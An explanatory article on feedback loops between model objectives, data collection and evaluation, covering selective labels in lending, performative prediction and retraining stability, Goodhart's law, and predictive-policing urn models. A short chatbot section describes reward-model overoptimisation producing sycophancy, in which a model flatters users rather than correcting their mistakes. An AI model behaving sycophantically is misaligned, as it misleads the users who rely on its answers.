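# Feedback loops between learned objectives, data collection and model evaluation

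## How do objectives, data and evaluation come to depend on one another?

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to recorded examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The fitted program, or model, takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction, a ranking or a piece of text, which somebody then acts on. The action often affects which facts enter the records next, and developers use those records to fit and test the next model. A feedback loop, in this sense, occurs when a model's outputs affect the data that people later use to train or judge it.

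*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) describes house-price algorithms as one example of a feedback loop. Their predictions influence real prices, which are then used to make later predictions. Such loops matter because developers can mistake the effects of a model's error for evidence that the model is right. Feedback loops are not always harmful, and some remove errors.

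### One turn of the cycle

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants a year, 600 salaried and 400 self-employed. In both groups, nine in ten applicants would repay a loan, but the lender does not know this. It has files on 200 old loans and wants a model to help it lend soundly.

The lender first chooses an objective, the quantity that training will maximize or minimize. Nobody can measure "sound lending" directly, so the lender instead uses the error in predicting whether past borrowers repaid. This error is a decent proxy, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for the one the lender cares about.

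Then it trains the model. The old files cover 190 salaried borrowers, and they give the right repayment rate of 90 per cent. They cover only ten self-employed borrowers, three of whom defaulted, so the model predicts 70 per cent for that group. (Three or more defaults in ten would turn up about 7 per cent of the time at the true rate. The lender was unlucky, but not freakishly so.)

Deployment follows the general pattern for automated decisions that Baumann (2025) describes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. The outcome is unknown at the time of the decision, so the model predicts it from the applicant's features (recorded facts about them), and a threshold turns the prediction into a yes or a no. This lender sets its threshold at 80 per cent, so it lends to all 600 salaried applicants and refuses all 400 self-employed applicants.

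A year later the lender records that 540 borrowers repaid and 60 did not. It doesn't know whether the other 400 would have repaid. Outcomes that exist only for cases an earlier decision let through are called selective labels. The lender then retrains the model, which means fitting it again on data gathered since the last version went into use. It adds 600 salaried loans to its files and no self-employed ones, so the estimate for the self-employed stays at 70 per cent. Finally, it tests the model on the year's loans. The model predicted that 90 per cent would repay, and 90 per cent did, so it gets a perfect score even though its estimate for the 400 people left out of the test is wrong by twenty points.

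### Three links

The objective shapes which data exist. If the lender had trained its model to predict fee income instead of repayment, it would have lent to different people and so collected different data.

The data, in turn, shape the next objective, even when nobody edits the formula. Suppose training minimises the average squared error

L(f) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where f(xᵢ) is the predicted chance that borrower i repays, yᵢ is 1 if the borrower did repay and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of borrowers on file. The sum runs only over people on file. At the start the self-employed make up ten of 200 terms, or 5 per cent of the objective. After one year they make up ten of 800, and after five years ten of 3,200, about 0.3 per cent. A mistake about them costs less and less in the total, although they are still 40 per cent of the people who apply.

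Evaluation completes the feedback loop because the lender uses it to decide which model to keep. A rival model might predict 88 per cent for salaried applicants and 90 per cent for self-employed ones. Across all 1,000 applicants, its predictions would miss the true rate by 1.2 points on average, against 8 points for the current model. But on the loans the lender made, the rival would miss by two points and the current model by none, so the lender would keep the current model.

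This last link may be the one most worth repairing. Kozodoi (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tried to correct both the training and the evaluation of credit models for the absence of refused applicants. Inferring labels for some of these applicants improved the models only modestly. Correcting the evaluation was much more promising, raising estimated profit by about eight per cent when the lender used the corrected evaluation to choose how many applicants to accept.

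### What makes it a loop

A skewed sample can mislead a model without any feedback loop. If the invented lender had accepted every applicant for a year, the ten unlucky files would still have skewed its first model. But of the next 400 self-employed borrowers, 360 would have repaid, and its estimate of their repayment rate would have risen to 367 out of 410, or 89.5 per cent. Ordinary data correct a one-off bias like this. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) make this point formally in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*: if new cases join the training data whatever the decision was, the model has a memory but no feedback through its training set.

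A badly chosen metric is a different fault. Suppose the lender counted a loan as good once the borrower had made three payments. It would then approve people who default in the fourth month, even if it had complete records on every applicant, because more data of the same kind cannot correct a wrong definition. Lending decisions did not create this fault, but the two faults combine easily, since a lender with a bad definition of success will mostly collect data on customers likely to meet that definition.

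### Five places where a decision can come back

Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on automated decisions and sorted the feedback loops in them into five types by what the decision changes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, adopts their scheme. Lending can exhibit all five types, sometimes at once.

| Loop | What the decision changes | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
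| Sampling | Who comes forward | Self-employed people hear of the refusals and stop applying |
| Individual | The person | A refused trader cannot buy stock, and the business weakens |
| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high interest rate, set because of predicted risk, makes default likelier |
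| ML model | The training or test data | The lender learns about repayment only from people it lent to |

These distinctions matter because the same symptom can need different treatment. In the individual loop, the later data are accurate. The trader has become a worse risk, and better measurement would only confirm it. In the feature and outcome loops, the person may be as creditworthy as before while the recorded numbers become less accurate. A sampling loop can be very hard to notice. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that work badly for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using the product, the developer receives recordings only from people for whom the product already works well.

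Some feedback loops arise when people act strategically to change their scores. For example, a loan applicant might open several credit lines to raise a credit score without any change in their ability to repay. Pagan and colleagues class this gaming of recorded features as an adversarial feature loop.

### Reinforcing and self-correcting loops

A reinforcing loop enlarges a disturbance with each pass, and a self-correcting loop shrinks it. Engineers call these positive and negative feedback, which can confuse readers because other writers use "negative" to mean harmful.

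The interest-rate loop reinforces itself because higher predicted risk brings a higher rate, which causes more defaults, which raise the predicted risk. The loan example would instead be self-correcting if all ten of the old self-employed borrowers had repaid. The model would then predict 100 per cent repayment and the lender would accept all 400 applicants. After 40 of them defaulted, the estimate would fall to 370 out of 410, close to the true rate. With the same threshold, the lender therefore corrects an overestimate of repayment within a year, but an underestimate can last indefinitely.

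Pagan and colleagues simulated the loops in a recommender system, software that chooses what to show each user, with 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling version, users left if they got no recommendation, and newcomers tended to belong to whichever group was already larger. The less interested group fell from 504 users to 89. In the feature version, the system began by underestimating one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and new clicks removed that bias over time. The results depend on assumptions the researchers chose, so they show that loops can worsen or correct bias but are little evidence of how often each happens.

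In their run of the ML model loop, the system eventually learned about the group it had neglected, because measurement noise happened to push a few of the group's members over the threshold. This suggests a remedy called exploration, which means deliberately making some decisions at random to observe their outcomes.

### The same cycle in chatbots

A lender can see whether a loan was repaid. Most chatbot answers have no such outcome, so developers have to build the measure themselves.

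One common measure is a reward model, which scores another model's answers. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and developers train the reward model to predict their picks. It can then score answers that no person has read.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes that score as its objective. The chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. If developers then collect new comparisons of the chatbot's answers, the chatbot determines which answers the next reward model learns from, much as the lender's approvals determined its files.

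The score is still a proxy for what we want. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while what we want from the model declines. For example, if raters prefer agreeable answers, training can produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users instead of correcting their mistakes.

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a list of mathematics problems with known answers. When a task has no single right answer, developers often use a language model, called a model judge, to grade the answers.

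A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their benchmark scores or by people's votes. Developers look at the ranking when they decide what to release and what to work on next, so it affects a whole industry in roughly the way the test on last year's loans affected the lender.

Text written by models also ends up in training data. Models trained repeatedly on such text can lose quality or variety, which is called model collapse. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that repeatedly training a model on its own output mostly left its traits unchanged or weakened them. It also warns that a trait can easily grow stronger if a provider keeps updating the model on user feedback that rewards it.

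### Where the ideas came from

The earliest precedent in this literature is Merton (1948). *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* describes a sound bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour of insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that prompts behaviour that makes it come true, after which "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers as strikebreakers, which left many of those workers little other employment. When some then worked as strikebreakers, the unionists cited it as evidence for their belief.

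Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, later proposed testing for a self-fulfilling prophecy by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different reality. Biggs also required that at least some of those involved mistake the result for independent evidence. The lender who refuses the self-employed does not meet this standard, because the refused applicants would still have repaid and the lender only fails to see evidence against the false belief. The lender who charges them a ruinous rate and watches them default does meet it. Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for prediction that changes the distribution of the data it is about, and they call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged.

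A second line of thought concerns Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities start using it for control. The law comes from *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a paper first published in 1975 about Britain's troubled experience with a new monetary policy after 1971. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the regularity can be genuine. It depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected, and using it for control may change them. The popular version of the law, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", comes from *Improving ratings*, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 essay on the auditing of British universities.

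Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more heavily decisions depend on a social indicator, the more pressure people face to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. For example, a police force judged on the share of crimes it solves can raise that share by not recording unsolved ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart, and all four are easy to picture at the lender's desk:

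- Regressional: the applicants with the very highest scores are partly those whose scores contain lucky errors.
- Extremal: the lender offers loans ten times larger than any on file, where the old relation between score and repayment may not hold.
- Causal: the lender alters an applicant's score directly, which does nothing for the applicant's ability to repay.
- Adversarial: applicants arrange their affairs to look good on the score.

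Any of these can happen in a single round of lending. In a feedback loop, the results of that round are then used to train and test the next model.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) treats feedback loops as a software maintenance problem. Drawing on work at Google, it distinguishes direct loops from hidden ones. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, as the lender's does. Sculley and colleagues note that some randomisation, or shielding part of the data from the model's influence, can reduce this effect. A hidden loop connects two systems through the outside world. For example, if one program picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews, improving either changes what users click on in both. The two systems can also belong to different companies. Sculley and colleagues imagine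 two investment firms whose stock-market models affect each other's trades, so that a bug in one firm's model shows up in the other firm's data.

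## When does a loop amplify an error, and when does it settle?

When a lender overestimates some borrowers' risk and charges them more, it causes extra defaults that feed into its next model. The mistake shrinks with every retraining if the extra defaults raise the next estimate by less than the original mistake, and grows if they raise it by more. Most of the mathematics of feedback loops is about the ratio of that increase to the original mistake.

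Economists debated a simpler version of this question long before machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics could not produce reliable forecasts, because an authoritative forecast would change what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can be correct even when people react to it. If the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, and both are on a scale from 0 to 1, then a plot of outcome against forecast must cross the diagonal somewhere. The forecast at that point comes true. The argument proves that such a forecast exists but does not provide a method for finding it.

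### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in a paper also called *Performative Prediction*, carried the idea over to machine learning. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Textbook theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that appears once model θ is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or penalty for error, on a case z, then its performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

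PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), with that distribution held fixed. The definition of stability therefore leaves out how switching models would change the data. Retraining also treats the data distribution as fixed, so it leaves a stable model unchanged.

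A coin example from the paper shows how far apart the two can be. A coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, and publishing a forecast shifts that chance by a fifth of the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. (A second coin, with the same lean towards tails, mirrors the first.) A forecast of 70 per cent raises the chance to 74. Retraining then gives a forecast of 74, which makes the chance 74.8, and the process settles at the stable model, which forecasts 75 per cent and matches the outcome.

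The optimal model forecasts an 83 per cent chance of heads, but the coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time, so the forecast is almost seven points too high. Its average squared error is still slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the exaggerated forecast has made the coin less random.

A developer can lower performative risk by predicting the current data better, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning, or by pushing people into behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering. "Optimal" therefore refers only to the loss, and the people whose behaviour changed may not like the result.

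A stable model is not necessarily a good one either. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce give no evidence against them even when a better model exists. A developer can easily check stability by collecting current data, refitting, and seeing whether the new model does any better on those data. Checking optimality is harder because it requires knowing what data every alternative model would have produced, and the developer has not deployed those models.

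### How strong can the influence be?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if predictions influence the data weakly enough. Their condition combines three quantities. (The paper writes them as ε, β and γ, but Latin letters avoid a clash with Hardt's symbols later.)

- Sensitivity, s, is how far the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit. The measure is the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how much moves and how far.
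- Smoothness, b, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. A low b means that small changes in the data have small effects on training.
- Curvature, c, is how quickly the slope steepens as the parameters move away from the best fit. High curvature means a steep-sided bowl with a clear lowest point.

The proof takes a few steps. Suppose two models' parameters are a distance Δ apart. The data they produce differ by at most sΔ, so the slopes of the two training losses differ by at most bsΔ. Since the slope rises by at least c for each unit away from the minimum, the two minima can be at most bsΔ/c apart. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by no more than

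ρ = s × b / c

If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Ten rounds cut the distance to that model by a factor of about 1,000 at ρ = 0.5, but up to 35 per cent of the distance can remain at ρ = 0.9. Weak influence also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one. They are at most 2Ls/c apart, where L is how fast the loss can change as a data point moves.

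Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly retrained its model, using records of 18,357 borrowers from a public credit-scoring dataset. Applicants could manipulate three of ten recorded features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when these features were hard to change, but not when they were easy to change. A variant that adjusted the model by one small step per round also settled in the settings where features were harder to change. None of those settings met the theoretical condition for that method, so the condition is stricter than necessary. But the researchers chose the rule by which applicants responded, so the simulation cannot establish whether retraining would settle in real lending.

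The condition also rules out a very common arrangement, in which the outcome switches when a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose a model outputs a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if that number is at least one half and 1 otherwise. If the model predicts 1, the outcomes are 0, so retraining gives a model that predicts 0. The outcomes are then 1, and the predictions alternate forever. No stable model exists because the outcome jumps from 1 to 0 at one half and so never meets Simon's diagonal, where the outcome equals the prediction.

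Any decision based on a threshold can create such a jump. A doctor who treats every patient above a certain predicted risk changes the prospects of a patient just above the line but not those of a patient just below it. For this reason, Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice".

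Strong influence can make a stable model hard to find, even without jumps. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show that once ρ passes 1, a stable model may still exist, but finding it can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem they consider unlikely to have an efficient algorithm. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly. It is a worst-case result, so a stable model may still be easy to find in particular loops with strong influence.

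Developers can avoid both obstacles by choosing at random among several models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) considers algorithms that update a model after each new case and whose average regret, the gap between their average loss and that of the best single model in hindsight, approaches zero. Many standard methods have this property. If a developer keeps every version and draws one at random for each new decision, no single model can beat this mixture on the mixture's own data by more than the average regret, whatever effect predictions have. In the alternating example, refitting on the whole history instead of the latest batch brings the predictions close to one half, which is also the optimum. The drawback was that a developer had to release many versions. Farina and Perdomo later cut the number to roughly the number of parameters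 times the logarithm of the precision wanted. That may be practical for a credit score with ten inputs, but not for a large neural network, whose loss also lacks the bowl shape that the method needs. A stable mixture can also still perform badly, since in the worst cases stable solutions have the highest performative risk of all.

### Retraining with a persistent signal

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) approaches strong influence differently, by assuming that part of each outcome does not depend on the model. Its example is a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently. Watch time then depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction.

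Let f*(x) be the quality of video x and f(t) the prediction for it by version t of the model. Hardt assumes that average watch time is

α f* + β f(t)

where α is the strength of the signal and β is the model's own influence. The next version minimises squared error plus a penalty, δ times the square of the prediction. Adding a penalty of this kind is called regularisation, and it normally stops a model from fitting noise. In this case it limits the feedback.

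For a single video with average watch time m, training picks the number a that minimises (a − m)² + δa². The slope of this expression, 2(a − m) + 2δa, is zero when a = m/(1 + δ). Substituting the formula for average watch time gives the whole retraining process in one line:

f(t+1) = (α f* + β f(t)) / (1 + δ)

To find where it settles, set f(t+1) and f(t) to the same value f. Then (1 + δ)f = α f* + βf, and so

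f = α f* / (1 + δ − β)

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by β/(1 + δ). Retraining therefore settles if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, or if it starts exactly at this point. Otherwise it does not settle.

With α = 0.2, β = 0.7 and δ = 0, a model that starts by predicting zero next predicts 0.2 f*, then 0.34 f*, then 0.44 f*, and settles at 0.67 f*. With β = 1.1, the first predictions are similar, at 0.2 f*, 0.42 f* and 0.66 f*, but they keep growing and pass 11 f* by the twentieth round. A penalty of δ = 0.5 stops this growth, and retraining settles at 0.5 f*.

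| Influence β | Penalty δ | Error multiplied each round by | Starting error left after ten rounds | Settles at (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 3% | 0.67 f* |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 35% | 2 f* |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 259% | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.5 f* |
| −0.7 | 0 | −0.7 | 3% | 0.12 f* |

The last row describes a self-negating prediction, such as a forecast that a road will be empty, which draws drivers onto it. The error changes sign each round and shrinks. If β were −1.1, the error would still change sign but would grow, so a self-negating loop can also fail by overcorrecting.

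In the third row, where β = 1.1 and there is no penalty, the formula still gives a performatively stable model, at −2 f*. This model predicts its own data perfectly but ranks the videos in exactly the wrong order. Retraining moves away from it, but a developer who happened to start with it would see no reason to change it.

The penalty also makes the model's predictions inaccurate. In the fourth row, the model predicts 0.5 f* while people watch for 0.75 f*, so its predictions are always a third too low. Removing the penalty to correct this would restart the runaway growth. Anagnostides and colleagues warn more generally that adding regularisation to force convergence can remove the equilibria of interest.

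In Hardt's basic model, the ranking is preserved because every prediction settles at the same multiple of quality. If only the ranking matters, the platform can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round instead of penalising them. Hardt proves that this preserves the ranking signal for any positive β, however large. The paper applies similar reasoning to language models retrained partly on model-written text, where fresh real data is the signal.

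Hardt writes that if a click depends 90 per cent on display position and 10 per cent on quality, repeated retraining will still settle on quality "eventually". With those weights (α = 0.1 and β = 0.9), however, an error takes 22 rounds to shrink to a tenth of its size. A platform that retrained monthly would need almost two years, and by then many of the videos would no longer matter.

### Equal items, unequal influence

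A platform rarely influences all items equally. A video that autoplays on the home page probably gains more from a high prediction than one people must search for. Hardt allows for this by giving each item its own influence, β(x), so the settled predictions are no longer the same multiple of each item's quality.

Suppose two videos are equally good, with α = 0.2 and no penalty, but β is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Their predictions settle at 0.67 and 0.40 times their quality, so the video that the platform influences more looks two-thirds better. It would still rank higher if it were 30 per cent worse, because its prediction would then be 0.7 × 0.67 = 0.47 times the other video's quality, which is above 0.40.

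Testing the model on new watch times would not reveal the problem, because people do watch the first video for 0.67 and the second for 0.40, as predicted. The predictions accurately describe how long people will watch each video given how the platform displays it, but the platform may read them as a measure of quality.

A penalty narrows the gap. With δ = 0.5, the predictions for the two videos settle at 0.25 and 0.20, so the first is only 25% higher. Larger penalties narrow the gap further, but they also push every prediction towards zero, where noise in real data would make small differences hard to see.

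Hardt also offers a way to measure the model's influence directly. If both predictions start at zero, the first video's prediction rises to 0.20 and then 0.34, so its second change is 0.7 times its first. The other video's prediction rises to 0.20 and then 0.30, a ratio of 0.5. With no penalty, these ratios are the two values of β. Subtracting the model's influence leaves 0.2 for both videos, so they are equally good. The calculation needs precise averages and an influence that stays constant between rounds. If tastes or the page layout change, the ratio reflects those changes as well as the model's effect.

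### What the optimistic result needs

Hardt's theorem justifies relying on repeated retraining to reach the truth only if the recorded outcomes are accurate and the data keep covering every kind of case.

Suppose first that the recorded outcome contains no independent signal, so that α = 0. With β = 1 and no penalty, f(t+1) = f(t), and the first model's predictions come true in every later round. With a smaller β, the predictions shrink toward zero at a rate that depends on β. If two videos start with equal predictions but have β values of 0.7 and 0.5, the first video's prediction is about 29 times the second's after ten rounds, even though the data contain no information about quality. The urn model of predictive policing has this multiplicative form because police in the model record crime only where they are sent.

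The recorded outcome can also contain a real signal other than quality. In the theorem, f* represents quality, but mathematically it is whatever persists in the recorded outcome when the model's influence is removed. If people leave certain long videos running while they sleep, those extra hours are part of f*, and retraining will preserve them just as it preserves quality. Recommendations may also change what viewers like, which changes f* itself. Retraining can then still gradually remove the effects of the first model, but it may not settle.

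The need for complete coverage comes from the proof. Each case's term in the total loss is weighted by how often the case occurs. Doubling or halving that weight does not change which prediction minimises the term, so the theorem holds even when the data is extremely lopsided. But if a case never occurs, its weight is zero, and every prediction for it fits equally well.

The lender who refuses all self-employed applicants is in that position. The applicants' repayment rate is a stable signal, but the lender gets no new outcomes to put into Hardt's formula.

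Accepting a handful of self-employed applicants would satisfy the theorem, but the theorem assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit each kind of case separately. Five such loans a year would give a very noisy estimate, and a simpler model that had to use one rule for both groups would fit mainly the salaried borrowers, who supply nearly all the data.

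## What happens when a model's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded?

The lender gets no data on applicants it refuses, and police departments have a milder version of this problem. Officers record the offences they come across, so a district with more patrols tends to have more recorded crime, even if its residents offend no more than anyone else. Predictive policing software uses these records to forecast where crime will occur, and commanders use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols.

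In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined this loop using drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in the rest of the city.

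Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large American vendor, on the police's drug records for each day of 2011. The algorithm assumes that each recorded crime temporarily raises the risk of another in the same place. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups.

The algorithm produced that disparity without a feedback loop, by reproducing a skew already in the records. To add a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes into the next day's forecast. The predicted gap between targeted and untargeted places then grew faster than it had without the extra crimes. This shows that a loop could widen the gap, but the size of the effect depends on the assumed 20 per cent.

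PredPol responded that it used neither drug offences nor arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that the Oakland data were police crime reports, which the article had described loosely. This only partly answers the objection, since police usually find drug offences themselves. The Markup (2021) also noted that the study did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and that few independent reviews existed because vendors had not published their raw data.

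### Two neighbourhoods and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) simplifies the problem to one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains balls marked A or B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols that area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball with the same mark goes into the urn. The share of A balls is therefore both the record of past crime and the chance that the next patrol goes to A.

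Suppose crime is equally common in both areas. The patrols should end up evenly split, but the share of A balls settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each kind at the start, every long-run split is equally likely. The urn counts crimes found without dividing by the number of visits, so the officer never discovers that the areas have the same crime rate.

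Now suppose a visit to A has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime and a visit to B has an 11 per cent chance. If the patrols start evenly split, A supplies 47.6 per cent of the new balls, which is its true share of crime. But these balls reduce A's share of patrols. Once A gets 47.6 per cent of patrols, it supplies only 45.2 per cent of new balls, and its share keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that it falls to zero, so in the long run every patrol goes to B.

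However, this long-run result can take extremely long to appear. If the two piles of balls start equal and grow at their average rates, A's share falls to a third only after B's pile has grown about 2,000-fold, and to a tenth only after B's pile has grown 31 billion-fold. Over any realistic period, the starting records and luck would matter much more than a one-point difference in crime.

Patrols converge on one area faster when old records are discarded. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in two areas of Oakland, giving each record a 1 per cent chance of being deleted every round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the area with more estimated drug use, although it had only 56.7 per cent of the two areas' total.

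### Adding residents' reports

Residents also report crimes, and they do so whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports to the urn with weight w_r, and give crimes that officers discover the remaining weight, w_d = 1 − w_r. Let x be A's share of patrols, d the rate at which a visiting officer discovers crime, and r the rate at which residents report it. Each day the urn gains, on average,

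A balls: w_d d_A x + w_r r_A

B balls: w_d d_B (1 − x) + w_r r_B

The share stops moving when A's portion of the new balls equals x. Solving for that point gives the paper's formula:

x* = ν − √(ν² − w_r r_A / Δ)

where Δ = w_d (d_B − d_A) and ν = ½ + w_r (r_A + r_B) / (2Δ).

Suppose that discoveries and reports both match the true rates of 10 and 11 per cent. With equal weights, Δ is 0.005, ν is 11 and the last term under the root is 10. A's share is then 11 − √111, or 46.4 per cent, just over a point below its true share. The error grows quickly when reports count for little:

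| Weight on residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (the true share) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

Reports weaken the runaway effect without removing it, as Ensign and colleagues stress, but in their model accurate reports remove most of it. In the Oakland pair, equal weights would send about 60 per cent of patrols to the busier area instead of 56.7 per cent.

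For many crimes, residents report far more incidents than police discover. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses supply about 80 per cent of crime reports and police at the scene supply about 6 per cent. If officers discovered 6 per cent of the incidents in the urn model, A's share would settle within 0.2 percentage points of its true value. The model is therefore a much stronger argument against forecasting drug crime than against forecasting burglary, as long as residents' reports are accurate.

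### Correcting for where the police went

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction. If A gets 90 per cent of patrols and B gets 10 per cent, the department should discard 90 per cent of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10 per cent of those they discover in B. In the urn model, the officer draws a second ball after finding a crime and adds a new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour.

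This works because the urn now gains A balls at a rate of x × d_A × (1 − x) and B balls at a rate of (1 − x) × d_B × x. Both rates contain the factor x(1 − x), so the new balls arrive in the ratio d_A to d_B wherever the patrols go. Survey statisticians similarly give more weight to people whom their survey was less likely to reach.

Residents' reports don't need this filter because they don't depend on patrols. Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered crimes and count reports from the unvisited area at full weight. A department could do this without access to the vendor's code, since the filter changes only the input data. In 300 simulations of PredPol's algorithm, each covering a year, the unfiltered forecasts fluctuated widely. The filtered forecasts were still noisy but varied around the correct split.

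The filter throws away a lot of data and cannot help with an area that gets no patrols. It also assumes that officers and residents record crime at rates that match the true ones. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime, and their correction might fail if it is.

### Skewed reports

*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) studies a forecasting system that learns only from victims' reports. The paper uses a survey that asked about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who reported ranged from 13 per cent in one district to 33 per cent in others.

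Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime in Bogotá to match a victimisation survey, deleted the unreported crimes, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model selected as hot spots the 50 cells, each one square kilometre, with the highest predicted crime. Usaquén had the city's highest rate of victimisation and its lowest rate of reporting, and it got only 20 per cent as many hot spots as it should have had. Kennedy, where 28 per cent of victims reported the crime, got 126 per cent as many as it should have had. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to be selected.

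This simulation has no patrols, so the skew is not a feedback loop. It could become one if heavy or absent policing changed people's willingness to call the police. The direction of the skew is also hard to guess. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44 per cent of assaults between Black people, compared with 25 to 33 per cent for other racial pairings.

Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each prediction by the district's reporting rate. Most districts then got roughly the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong cells, because the adjustment multiplies every prediction in a district by the same factor. A full correction would need separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) instead compares each area's reporting profile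 with those of similar areas. This can flag odd records for review, but it doesn't estimate how much crime is missing.

### What happened in real cities

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of twenty boxes, each 500 feet on a side, to patrol when they had time. A random draw determined whether the boxes came from an algorithm or from the division's crime analyst, and officers did not know which. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

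The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm chose the boxes and the other days. Across the three divisions, police made 326 arrests inside the boxes on the algorithm's days and 169 on the other days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the difference to the algorithm picking places with more crime. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same on both sets of days in two divisions, and lower on the algorithm's days than on the other days in the third.

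This is good evidence that the software did not cause a large, immediate change in whom officers arrested, but weaker evidence against a smaller change. In the boxes of the Southwest division, the Black share of arrests was 70 per cent on analyst days and 76 per cent on algorithm days. With so few arrests, a rough 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from a 4-point fall to a 17-point rise.

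The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division and presumably added to the same crime records, so any gradual distortion would have affected both. Any bias the analysts shared with the algorithm would not show up either. Brantingham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of system and say "pessimism may be warranted" if police forecast discretionary offences or arrests instead.

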